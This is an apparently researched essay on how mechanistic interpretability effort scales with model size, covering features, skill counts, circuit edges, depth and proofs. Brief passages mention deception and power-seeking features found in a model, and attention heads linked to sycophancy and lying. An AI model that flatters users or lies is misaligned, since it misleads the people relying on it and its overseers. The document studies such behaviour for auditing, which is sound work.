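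Labels based on activating text also miss what a feature does. In a small model called Pythia, EleutherAI found a feature that was active on unrelated punctuation and function words. The explaining model produced the correct explanation, that the feature makes female pronouns more likely, only after it was given the tokens the feature promotes, such as "her" and "she". No set of activating passages would reveal this effect. Testing the explanation requires checking Pythia's predictions, which the low-compute scoring methods don't do.

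Templeton and colleagues show what a more thorough explanation involves. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, which suggested a label such as "typos in Python". They tried the same mistake in two other programming languages, and the feature was active there too. It was not active on a typo in ordinary English, but it was active on division by zero and invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represented errors in code. When they raised its activity on correct code, the model reported an error that didn't exist. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. They still suspected that other features cover other kinds of errors.

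If such a study takes four hours (an assumed figure), studying a billion features would take 2 million researcher-years, 48 times the estimate at five minutes per feature. When effort is extrapolated from the number of features, the standard of explanation can therefore matter as much as the count. Automated agents that run experiments as well as write labels could do some of this work.

Gao and colleagues ran one direct test of how useful labels are as a whole. They used a program that needs little compute to turn each feature's activating text into short word patterns, predicted every feature's activity in GPT-2 small from the patterns alone, and ran the rest of the model on the predictions. This worked better than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent words, and it improved with larger dictionaries. Performance was still far below the 99% that skeptics ask for, although the patterns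 were much simpler than the explanations a language model can write.

A label doesn't show whether a feature matters on a particular input either. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and looked for the features that led it to finish "John feels" with "sad". The two features that contributed most represented wanting to be alone and sadness. Apart from features tied to the start of the text, the second and third most active features merely responded to the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". The researchers also found features for deception and for seeking power, and warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. An auditor who finds a feature labeled "deception" still has to learn what the model uses it for. That depends on the feature's connections to other features, including those in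 later layers, and the price of a label doesn't include tracing those connections.

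## Scaling with the number of distinct behaviors

Following a feature's connections usually means tracing a circuit. Researchers trace circuits one behavior at a time, so counting behaviors fits the way they already work. It also fits what users and auditors care about, which is what the model does. Most of the baseline for GPT-2 small already comes in this unit. The estimate is then

effort = number of behaviors × effort per behavior

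Nobody has counted the behaviors of a language model, but one published theory at least makes them countable.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly with size even though particular abilities often appear abruptly. It proposes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a small algorithm, which the paper calls quanta and this section calls skills. It assumes that a model has either learned a skill or hasn't, that models learn the most useful skills first, and that how often each skill is needed to predict text follows a power law.

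With exponent a, the kth most useful skill helps on a share of tokens

p_k = k^(−(a+1)) ÷ ζ(a+1)

where ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^(−(a+1)) over every k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from b to c on the tokens that need it. A model with the n most useful skills has a loss of c on the tokens they cover and b on the rest:

loss after n skills = c + (b − c) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

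For large n, the sum is close to the area under the curve k^(−(a+1)) from n onward, which is n^(−a) ÷ a, divided by ζ(a+1). So

loss after n skills − c ≈ constant × n^(−a)

The left side is the gap between this model and one that knows every skill.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model 1,000 times as large then has 1,000 times as many skills, so behaviors give the same ratio as parameters. The ratio is lower if training text limits the number of skills. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the number of skills grows as the amount of text to the power 1/(a+1), and 1,000 times as much text gives about 590 times as many skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits and adds that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills.

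### Looking for skills in real models

Michaud and colleagues first built a task with known skills, in the form of 500 puzzles. Each input specified which puzzle a small network had to solve. For each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. Some puzzles were far more common than others, with frequencies following a power law. Larger networks learned more of the puzzles, roughly from most to least common. The loss on any one puzzle dropped suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

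The results for language models were less clear. The researchers measured the loss of seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Across the first six, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.08 in Filan's reading of the 2020 scaling laws. The largest didn't fit the trend, and they left it out. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They think several skills contribute to those predictions, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) offers some support for discrete skills. It reports sudden improvements during training at points where the loss on individual tokens looked smooth.

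To find the skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with more than 90% confidence. For each one they computed the gradient, a list of how much a small change to each parameter would change the loss. Two tokens that depend on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so the researchers used an algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups by how similar their gradients were. Many of the groups made sense, including one in which the model continued a sequence of numbers. Most consisted of predictions of one token, usually for a consistent reason. The groups are only collections of examples, so somebody would still have to explain the mechanism behind each.

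If a is 0.083, group sizes should fall with a slope of about −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24, which they consider compatible because their uncertainty is at least 0.2. On the puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1.

The sample was also too small to find the rarer skills. With a = 0.08, the 470th most common skill helps on about one token in 10,000, and the millionth on one in 40 million. Finding 25 examples of the millionth skill would take about a billion tokens. The method compares every token with every other, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't scale.

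### What explaining the common behaviors achieves

With a = 0.08, halving the remaining loss takes 2^(1/0.08) = 2^12.5, or about 5,800, times as many skills. If someone has explained the 1,000 most useful skills, the next halving requires explaining 5.8 million in total. This multiplier is very sensitive to a. The value of 0.083 measured on Pythia gives 4,200. The slope of the groups implies that a is 0.24, which gives a multiplier of 18, but an error of 0.2 in either direction allows anything from a factor of 5 to a factor of 34 million. The loss curve gives a more precise value of a, provided the theory is right.

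An auditor only has to match the model under study, which has a finite number of skills. Suppose GPT-2 small has a million skills (an invented figure) and a model 1,000 times as large has a billion. The table shows how many skills the auditor would have to explain, starting with the most common, to recover a given share of the improvement from all of the model's skills.

| Share recovered | Skills to explain, small model | Skills to explain, large model | Ratio | Implied effort exponent |
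|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 400 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 87,000 | 9.7 million | 110 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 770,000 | 580 million | 750 | 0.96 |

A team that had explained the first 105 skills of the small model would have recovered half of the improvement, with 99.99% of the list still unexplained. Recovering half for the large model would take only four times as many skills, so the team might conclude that interpretability scales very well. But effort grows almost in proportion to parameters if the goal is to recover the 99% that skeptics ask for. So any plan that starts with common behaviors will make fast early progress, and a scaling exponent measured during that period will be far too low.

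The table assumes that every skill takes the same effort to explain. The 770,000 skills would take about 320,000 researcher-years at the five person-months inferred for greater-than, but 32 researcher-years at five minutes each.

### Where one behavior ends and the next begins

That 10,000-fold range exists because "behavior" can mean very different things. Completing "Once upon a" with "time" might count as one behavior, and so might choosing the right name with a circuit of 26 heads.

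No one has a rule for deciding where one behavior ends and another begins. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that circuit researchers define a task by assembling a dataset of examples, then look for a single circuit that handles all of them. This can hide the fact that the examples rely on two circuits. When they mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, the standard method returned one circuit for Llama 3.1 8B. That circuit reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the boxes, which was as good as or better than the circuits found separately for each task. But the separate addition circuit was useless on boxes, and the separate box circuit reproduced only 12% of performance on addition. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit corresponds to one behavior.

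They also wrote 32 variants of four well-studied tasks, changing the sentence structure, the difficulty or the subject matter. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. Merging two variants only when both circuits transfer therefore gives a much higher count of behaviors than merging them when at least one does.

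Automatic grouping still requires choosing how finely to divide behaviors. Rai and colleagues grouped examples by which connections mattered most to each one. For a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, a standard statistic for choosing the number of groups gave seven. It gave too many groups for smaller mixtures, so they set the number for those by hand. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a later attempt to cluster what Pythia models do, acknowledges that different settings could move the boundaries between clusters.

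*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also criticizes the quantization model for usually treating skills as independent and for yielding groups that often don't match skills a person would recognize. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes rival accounts in which a skill has prerequisites. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes one such account and reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of parameters well but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. If skills build on one another, researchers can't simply explain them one by one in order of frequency, and explaining a rare skill may first require explaining several others.

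### Whether later behaviors take less work

Dependence between behaviors could also save effort, because studying one circuit shortens the study of another that shares its parts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect-object task with one in which the model reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the color of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads in GPT-2 medium that mattered most to either task, 25 (78%) mattered to both. On both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer.

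The model chose the right color only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the three heads that steer attention away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task were also active on the color questions, but affected right and wrong colors alike. A fourth head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. When they made all four heads attend to the wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. This result is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap itself.

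Circuits for less similar tasks overlapped less. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 medium has 18 components, 3 of which are also in the indirect-object circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital has 16 components and shares 4 with the indirect-object circuit.

The overlap also seemed to shrink in larger models. Merullo and colleagues ranked heads by their direct effect on the answer and compared the top ten for the color and indirect-object tasks. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 large, and none were in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads still did the same job on both tasks, so a researcher would know what kind of head to look for but would have to find them again. The comparison was preliminary and simpler than the one behind the 78% figure.

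If reuse reduces effort by the same proportion in both models, the reduction cancels out of the ratio, as repeated patterns do when scaling by parameters. But if a second behavior takes 22% of the effort of the first in a small model and as much effort as the first in a large one, effort per behavior rises by a factor of up to 4.5, which raises the exponent.

Overlap between circuits may also be less informative than it appears. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition and school science questions. With one of their two methods, switching off a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs that probably do general work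 for every task.

Circuits made of individual neurons gave the opposite result. Switching off a task's own neurons did about 29 points more damage than switching off another task's. But the neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLPs. A new behavior therefore seems to reuse mostly the same heads, while even two prompts for the same behavior seem to use largely different neurons.

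Results on related tasks are similarly mixed. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches on different tasks returned different but overlapping sets of heads, and that the shared part carried over between tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews earlier work on reuse and advises against assuming that reuse will or will not occur in a new setting.

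### Listing a small model's heuristics

A model small enough for people to list all its behaviors would settle much of this. Interpretability researchers have discussed online whether such a list is possible for models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Some of these models have only one or two layers and a few million parameters, yet they write passable childish English. One participant thought that, with enough work, people could list everything such a model does. Another expected to find a large collection of heuristics, because a one-layer model with 21 million parameters seemed to rely mostly on which words tend to follow the previous one or two.

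Michaud and colleagues applied their gradient method to a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, and many of the groups fit that description. In one, the model predicted "time" after "Once upon a", and in another it predicted the comma after openings like "One day". But in one group the model predicted a noun from earlier in the story, which takes more than a table of common word sequences.

One guess in the discussion was that translating a TinyStories model into ordinary code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled rules. Assuming 40 characters a line, 10 megabytes is 250,000 lines and 100 megabytes is 2.5 million. Assuming a person needs a minute per line, reading them all would take 2 to 21 researcher-years.

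Even if a TinyStories model is a collection of heuristics, it isn't clear what that would imply about GPT-2, let alone GPT-4. If larger models are the same but with more heuristics, then the number of heuristics is the right scaling variable and a TinyStories model could supply the baseline. But if they also contain general mechanisms that the tiny models lack, the baseline measures a different kind of work from what they require. One participant thought listing heuristics was premature and first wanted to know how a machine can talk at all. Another doubted that this has a short explanation.

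### The long tail

The quantization model ranks skills by how much they help predict text, which has little to do with how dangerous they are. With a = 0.08, a skill that helps on one token in 10 million ranks about 280,000th, and one that helps on one token in a billion ranks about 20 millionth. An auditor who starts with common behaviors would reach both very late. Rai and colleagues add that a method that averages over a dataset may only partly recover a mechanism that few of the examples use.

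Some worrying behaviors are common enough that they can turn up in ordinary conversation. One is sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies attention heads that matter to both sycophancy and lying, even when the prompts share no content, so work on one should help with the other. An auditor can prioritize common behaviors, but only once someone has thought of them.

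The difference between large and small models also lies in the tail. In the example above, the large model has 999 million skills that the small one lacks. Each helps on fewer than one token in 40 million, but together they cover about 13% of all tokens. An auditor who drew a million tokens at random would see more than 130,000 of these skills, nearly all of them only once. One example is too few to show which other inputs a skill covers.

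## Scaling with depth and composition

Estimates based on behaviors usually assume that a behavior takes about as much effort to explain in a large model as in a small one. Depth is the main reason to doubt this. The hard part of a circuit study is finding which earlier parts of the network feed which later ones, and a deeper network has more earlier parts to check. For example, researchers studying indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small had to look for the heads that supplied each head they had already found. A head in that model's last layer can read from any of the 132 heads in the 11 layers before it. In a 60-layer model with 170 heads per layer, a head in the last layer can read from about 10,000.

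### How one attention head uses another

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and worked out how one head can use another's output. A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, which produce its queries, keys and values. An earlier head writes to the same stream, so it can affect a later head in three ways. Query composition changes what the later head looks for, key composition changes which positions match, and value composition changes the information the later head moves.

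Unlike query and key composition, value composition doesn't change where the later head attends, so the two heads together behave like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each move information forward one token together move it forward two.

The standard example of key composition is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose that "Ada Quill" appears in a text, that "Ada" appears again later, and that each word is one token.

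1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Quill" attends to the word before it and records in the stream that this word was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in the second layer forms a query for positions that follow an "Ada".
3. Its key at "Quill" contains the record from step 1, so the head attends to "Quill".
4. The head copies what it finds there, which raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

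A one-layer network has no earlier head to write the record in step 1. It can copy a word from earlier in the text, but only to places where general word statistics make that word plausible. Induction heads don't depend on those statistics. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer network a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and its induction heads still found the right positions.

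Someone who looked only at the induction head would see that it attends to the right word without learning how it found it. To explain it, a researcher also has to find the previous-token head, and two layers of 12 heads contain 144 possible pairs. Elhage and colleagues scored every pair directly from the weights:

composition score = ‖W_later W_earlier‖ ÷ (‖W_later‖ × ‖W_earlier‖)

The matrix W_earlier determines what the earlier head writes, and the matrix W_later determines what the later head reads. The double bars measure the size of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads the same directions that the earlier one writes. The researchers subtracted the score that random matrices would get.

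Even in a two-layer network, the first list of connections between heads was incomplete. Only one first-layer head seemed to feed the second layer, through key composition with the induction heads. The researchers later found a bug in their software, and the corrected scores showed more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

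### Layers, pairs and paths

The simplest count for GPT-2 small is its 12 layers, and the next simplest is the number of pairs of heads in different layers. The 12 layers form 66 pairs, and each pair of layers contains 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, so there are 66 × 144 = 9,504 pairs of heads. Each of these can compose in three ways, which gives 28,512 possible connections between heads.

The third count is the number of paths from an input token to the output. Elhage and colleagues leave out the MLPs and some rescaling steps and hold the attention patterns fixed. Each layer then passes the stream on unchanged and adds what its heads contribute, so the whole network is a product with one factor per layer:

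(1 + h_1 + … + h_12) × (1 + h_1 + … + h_12) × … × (1 + h_1 + … + h_12)

The 1 stands for skipping the layer, and each h is a different head. Multiplying this out gives one term for each path. A path makes one of 13 choices at each of 12 layers, so the number of paths is

(heads per layer + 1)^layers = 13^12 ≈ 2 × 10^13

One of these paths skips every head, 144 go through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three. About three-quarters go through 11 or 12 heads.

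Even this count is incomplete, because it takes the attention patterns as given. A head in the last layer computes its attention pattern by comparing queries with keys, and each query and key is a sum over 13^11 paths. Each comparison therefore has 13^22 terms, or about 3 × 10^24.

The table applies the three counts to the example model with 124 billion parameters and 60 layers. Assuming heads stay the same size as in GPT-2 small, this model has 170 heads per layer. The last column uses the invented baseline of 10 researcher-years and an exponent of 1.

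| Count | GPT-2 small | Example model | Ratio | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 60 | 5 | 50 researcher-years |
| Pairs of heads in different layers | 9,504 | 51 million | 5,400 | 54,000 researcher-years |
| Paths through the attention heads | 2 × 10^13 | 10^134 | 4 × 10^120 | 4 × 10^121 researcher-years |

Scaling by the number of layers gives a low estimate because it ignores width. Each layer of the example model has 200 times as many parameters as a layer of GPT-2 small, but the estimate assumes that it takes no longer to explain.

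Counting pairs of heads gives a higher estimate than counting parameters. With heads of a fixed size, the number of pairs grows with the square of both depth and width, while parameters grow with depth and the square of width. Pairs therefore grow roughly as parameters multiplied by layers, which here is 1,000 × 5, or about 5,000 times. Designers can also change the number of pairs without changing the model's size, since doubling the width of each head halves the number of heads and leaves about a quarter as many pairs.

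### Possible paths and connections in use

A common argument that circuit analysis can't keep up with large models is based on the path count. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, calls scalability arguably the field's most significant barrier and writes that "the complexity of potential circuits grows exponentially". Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, notes that a transformer with 70 billion parameters has thousands of attention heads across dozens of layers, and calls the way they compose a central question for safety and science.

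The number of paths through a network grows exponentially with depth, since each added layer multiplies it by the number of heads per layer plus one. This doesn't hold for model size in general. If a 12-layer network only gets wider, the number of paths grows roughly as the 12th power of the number of heads per layer, which is very steep but not exponential.

The more important word in Kendiukhov's sentence is "potential", because GPT-2 small's 2 × 10^13 paths all consist of the same few thousand connections between heads, plus each head's links to the input and output. Someone who understood every connection could work out any path from them, unless the meaning of a connection depends on the rest of the path.

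A computer can also measure how much long paths matter without visiting each one. Elhage and colleagues run the network once and record its attention patterns. They then run it again with those patterns fixed, saving each head's output without adding it to the stream, so the prediction depends only on the path that skips every head. Each later run adds the outputs saved in the previous run to the stream. The first of these brings in the paths through one head, and each one after that brings in paths one head longer. The fall in the loss at each step measures the contribution of the new paths. Fourteen runs would be enough for a 12-layer network.

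"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that paths through two heads, called virtual heads, reduced the loss only slightly in a two-layer network. It suggests they might matter more in larger models. The test holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't measure query or key composition, which induction heads depend on.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about larger models. It treats a model as a graph in which an edge joins one component's output to a later component's input. Each attention head has separate inputs for queries, keys and values, and each MLP is a single component. By this count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, has 3.88 million, which is 119 times as many, and about 105 times the parameters.

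Their method gives every edge a number between 0 and 1. At 1, the later component receives the earlier one's real output. At 0, it receives the output from a slightly altered prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name. Training adjusts all the numbers together to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. An older method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time, which would take far too long on CodeLlama.

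When CodeLlama evaluated logical expressions made of "true" and "false", circuits with about 1,550 edges, 0.04% of the total, matched the full model's performance. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports circuits that keep 2.9% of the edges for the indirect-object task and 1.2% for a task about gendered pronouns, which in GPT-2 small would be about 940 and 390 edges. If these figures are typical, a circuit in a model 105 times as large has two to four times as many edges, so effort per behavior would grow as parameter count to the power of only 0.1 to 0.3.

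The comparison is rough because the tasks and search methods differ. On a version of the indirect-object task with many sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit that described the model as well as the next-best method's circuit did, with 2.65 times fewer edges. So changing the method can alter the number of edges as much as changing the model does. An edge in CodeLlama also covers more computation than an edge in GPT-2 small, because CodeLlama's residual stream is almost seven times as wide and each MLP counts as one component however many neurons it has.

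Replacing these coarse components with features greatly increases the number of candidate edges. With a dictionary of 131,072 features at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, there are about 1.1 trillion pairs of features in different layers. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the obstacle for existing searches. Most of them need a separate experiment for each candidate edge, and methods that learn a value for each edge need a number of parameters that grows with the square of the dictionary size. Computers do this searching, though, and people read only the edges that remain.

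Reading the edges that remain after pruning can be quick. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies networks trained with most of their weights set to zero, so that each part has few connections. The researchers spent roughly one day on each of three pruned circuits, compared with the five person-months inferred for greater-than in GPT-2 small. They chose tasks that looked simple, and the one-day figure excludes training the networks and building the pruning method.

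Developers may also be able to make a circuit smaller after training. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) alternates between removing edges and retraining the model to recover its performance. Across eight models, the circuit for indirect objects became a median of 16 times easier to locate, while the one for completing documentation in code became only twice as easy. The gains were limited to the targeted behavior, so an auditor would have to repeat the process for each behavior. The auditor would also be explaining an altered model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that the design of the attention layers is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than parameter count.

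### Whether deeper models compose more

Circuits with the same number of edges can have chains of different lengths. The longest chain in the indirect-object circuit runs through four kinds of heads: previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover. If chains get longer as models get deeper, each behavior should take more effort to explain.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such longer chains. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and with math problems, because earlier studies had found that removing layers hurts math more than other tasks. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

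change in a later layer = ‖normal contribution − contribution after the skip‖ ÷ ‖normal contribution‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers did much more than skipping one in the second half, although both affected the model's prediction equally. Apart from a few layers at the top, the second half also had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens in the text. Csordás and colleagues concluded that layers in the second half mostly refine the current prediction, without building on one another's results.

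They then tested whether models use more depth on harder problems. If a model solves a question in steps, each using the last one's result, it should rely on later layers for questions with more steps. They computed an average depth, weighting each layer by its effect on later computation, for questions that combine different numbers of facts and for math problems of increasing difficulty. The average didn't rise with the number of facts or with the difficulty of the math.

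Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. They interpret this as a sign that the larger model does the same kind of computation in smaller steps. If they are right, the 60-layer model might have about as many distinct stages of computation as the 12-layer one, with each stage spread over more layers.

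The evidence is limited, since the main experiments used ten problems and the depth comparisons used 20 examples per level of difficulty. A linear map shows that two models hold similar information at similar depths, but they may have computed it differently. Models also seem able to learn to use depth, because small networks trained from scratch on math problems did use more layers for later steps. Large models do sometimes compose, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

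Later work mostly supports the finding about depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the ratio of effective to total depth stays stable, and that models appear to use no more of their depth on harder tasks. Versions of Qwen 2.5 trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not have significantly greater effective depth than the originals. The paper suggests that models gain new capabilities mainly from width and gain precision from depth.

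*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in the Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it by similarly large angles at every model size. In the middle layers, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

*Write Back the Δ* (2026) acknowledges research in which models lost up to half of their deeper layers with little damage, but points out that a layer can contribute less and still compute useful information. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes an account in which early layers guess common tokens and later layers use the context to correct the guesses, so the later layers would do more than polish the answer. Even if that account is wrong, Csordás and colleagues found that late layers affect predictions as much as early ones do, so an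 auditor couldn't skip them.

If both models use half of their layers to build on earlier results, the effect on an extrapolation depends on which count it uses. The ratio of layers stays at 5, and the ratio of head pairs barely changes. The ratio of paths changes dramatically, because six layers of GPT-2 small have about 4.8 million paths and 30 layers of the example model have about 10^67. This ratio is still absurdly large, which is another reason not to use paths as the scaling variable.

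### Shortening the chains with transcoders

Some chains are long only because several layers in a row pass on or strengthen the same feature. If each layer has its own dictionary, a feature that persists through eight layers can appear as eight features, and a person has to follow the links between them. In the cross-layer transcoders behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, one feature can write to many layers, so the eight features can become one, leaving seven fewer links to follow.

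The machine takes over some of the cost. A transcoder for each layer separately needs one output matrix per layer, while a cross-layer transcoder needs one for every combination of a source layer and a layer it can write to:

output matrices = layers × (layers + 1) ÷ 2

With a cross-layer design, GPT-2 small would need 78 decoder matrices instead of 12, and the 60-layer model would need 1,830 instead of 60. For the same number of features per layer, that is 6.5 times as many decoder parameters in GPT-2 small and about 30 times as many in the 60-layer model.

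The drawback is that the explanation may be less faithful to the model. Anthropic's unpatched replacement model often disagreed with the original, and even when the outputs match, a transcoder can compute them differently from the model. Suppose the model computes A in layer 3, uses A to compute B in layer 6, and uses B to compute C in layer 9. If B nearly always follows A in the training text, the transcoder can produce C directly from A, and the graph won't contain B. On an unusual prompt where something blocks B, the model wouldn't compute C, but the graph would still show A leading to C.

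Researchers can catch such errors by intervening on the original model, but they have to know which step to test. The transcoder's own features are also hard to test one at a time. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that deleting a single cross-layer feature usually has no effect because other features compensate. On average, only about 185 features had a measurable effect in Google's Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Meta's smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

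Gradient-based rankings can order the remaining features, but the paper focuses on circuits of at most 200 features because people can read those. The better ranking methods gave clearly different results up to about 400 features, so the choice of method matters most for readable circuits. Testing a shortened chain may mean deleting groups of features, and someone has to choose the groups.

### The price of a proof

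Anyone can measure the length of a proof about a chain of computation, while whether a person has understood the chain is a matter of judgment. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) constructs such proofs for small one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy, and its length is measured by the amount of computation needed to check it.

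The most direct proof is to run the model on every input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, that means 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. If the head attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, someone could check the attention scores for all 4,096 pairs of numbers and the copying effect for another 4,096, then work out the worst case from these two tables. That is about 2,000 times fewer items, but the guaranteed accuracy is lower because the worst entries in the two tables might never occur together.

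The paper compares its proofs by the computation they require, the accuracy they guarantee and the number of "unexplained dimensions", which is roughly how much of the model a proof still treats as a black box. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding led to better guarantees.

Composition makes proofs more expensive because errors accumulate. A description of a weight matrix always leaves a remainder with no obvious pattern. In a running network these remainders mostly cancel, but a proof can't assume that they do. Suppose that each layer's description adds an error of at most 1 and that each layer can at worst double the error it receives. The worst-case error after L layers is then

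1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−1) = 2^L − 1

The bound is 3 after two layers, 4,095 after 12 and about 10^18 after 60. The doubling is an invented figure, but the bound grows exponentially with depth for any growth factor above 1. The paper names such compounding errors as a key obstacle. Exponential growth may therefore describe the work of guaranteeing a circuit, which is closer to what enumerative safety requires, though it is a poor description of the work of reading one.

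*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies only one-layer transformers, so its proofs measure the difficulty of combining the parts of a single head but not of combining layers. Researchers could measure the latter by training one-, two- and three-layer networks on the same task and comparing the shortest proofs that guarantee the same accuracy. The rate at which those proofs lengthen would give an effort exponent for depth that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how long a project took. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The paper leaves open whether its approach can scale to larger models and says that much of the answer depends on whether mechanistic interpretability itself can. Proof length also leaves out the time people spent finding the mechanism that made the proof short.

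## Testing the chosen variable on models of intermediate size

Scaling interpretability effort by layers, features or parameters gives very different estimates for a frontier model, but also different estimates for models that researchers can already study. Researchers can therefore test their preferred variable on models somewhat larger than GPT-2 small before extrapolating to one 1,000 times its size.

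### Fitting the exponent and predicting the largest model

The test needs one analysis, such as finding and explaining the circuit that identifies indirect objects, and a fixed score at which it counts as finished.

1. Researchers carry out the analysis on several models of increasing size and record their hours on each.
2. For each candidate scaling variable, they fit an effort exponent to every model except the largest.
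3. They use each fit to predict the hours for the largest model and compare the predictions with the hours it really took.

The fit uses the extrapolation formula in logarithms, with c as a constant:

log(hours) = log(c) + effort exponent × log(scaling variable)

If effort follows a power law in the chosen variable, a graph of their logarithms is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The fit has to exclude the largest model because a free exponent can make the wrong variable appear to fit.

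In some series of models, the candidate variables give predictions too similar to test. The Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters have 12, 24 and 32 layers. If the analysis took 100 hours on the smallest and 200 on the next (invented figures), scaling by layers would give an exponent of 1 and predict 267 hours for the largest. Scaling by parameters would give an exponent of 0.32 and predict 333 hours. Ordinary variation between projects would hide that difference. The Qwen2.5 family would work better, because its 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models both have 28 layers. Scaling by layers predicts the same hours for both, while scaling by parameters with an exponent of 0.32 predicts 64% more for the larger one.

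The fit also needs a wide range of sizes. If a typical project takes twice or half the hours that the line predicts, fitting six Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters gives an exponent with a standard error of about 0.22. For a model 1,000 times as large as the baseline, an exponent that is off by one standard error changes the estimate by a factor of 4.6, and an exponent that is off by two standard errors changes it by a factor of 21. Adding the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models would reduce the standard error to about 0.15.

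A team that studies the models from smallest to largest has the most experience when it reaches the largest, which makes the estimated exponent too low. Using a separate team for each model would avoid this bias but add variation between teams.

Nobody appears to have published the researcher-hours spent repeating the same analysis on a series of models. The closest studies measure quantities that may not track effort, such as the number of heads in a circuit or how well people can predict what a neuron responds to.

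### Removing heads from six models

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each task he removed attention heads one at a time, most important first, and counted how many removals it took to eliminate 80% of the model's performance. He ran the factual task twice, once on facts that every model in the family knew and once on the facts that the model being tested knew.

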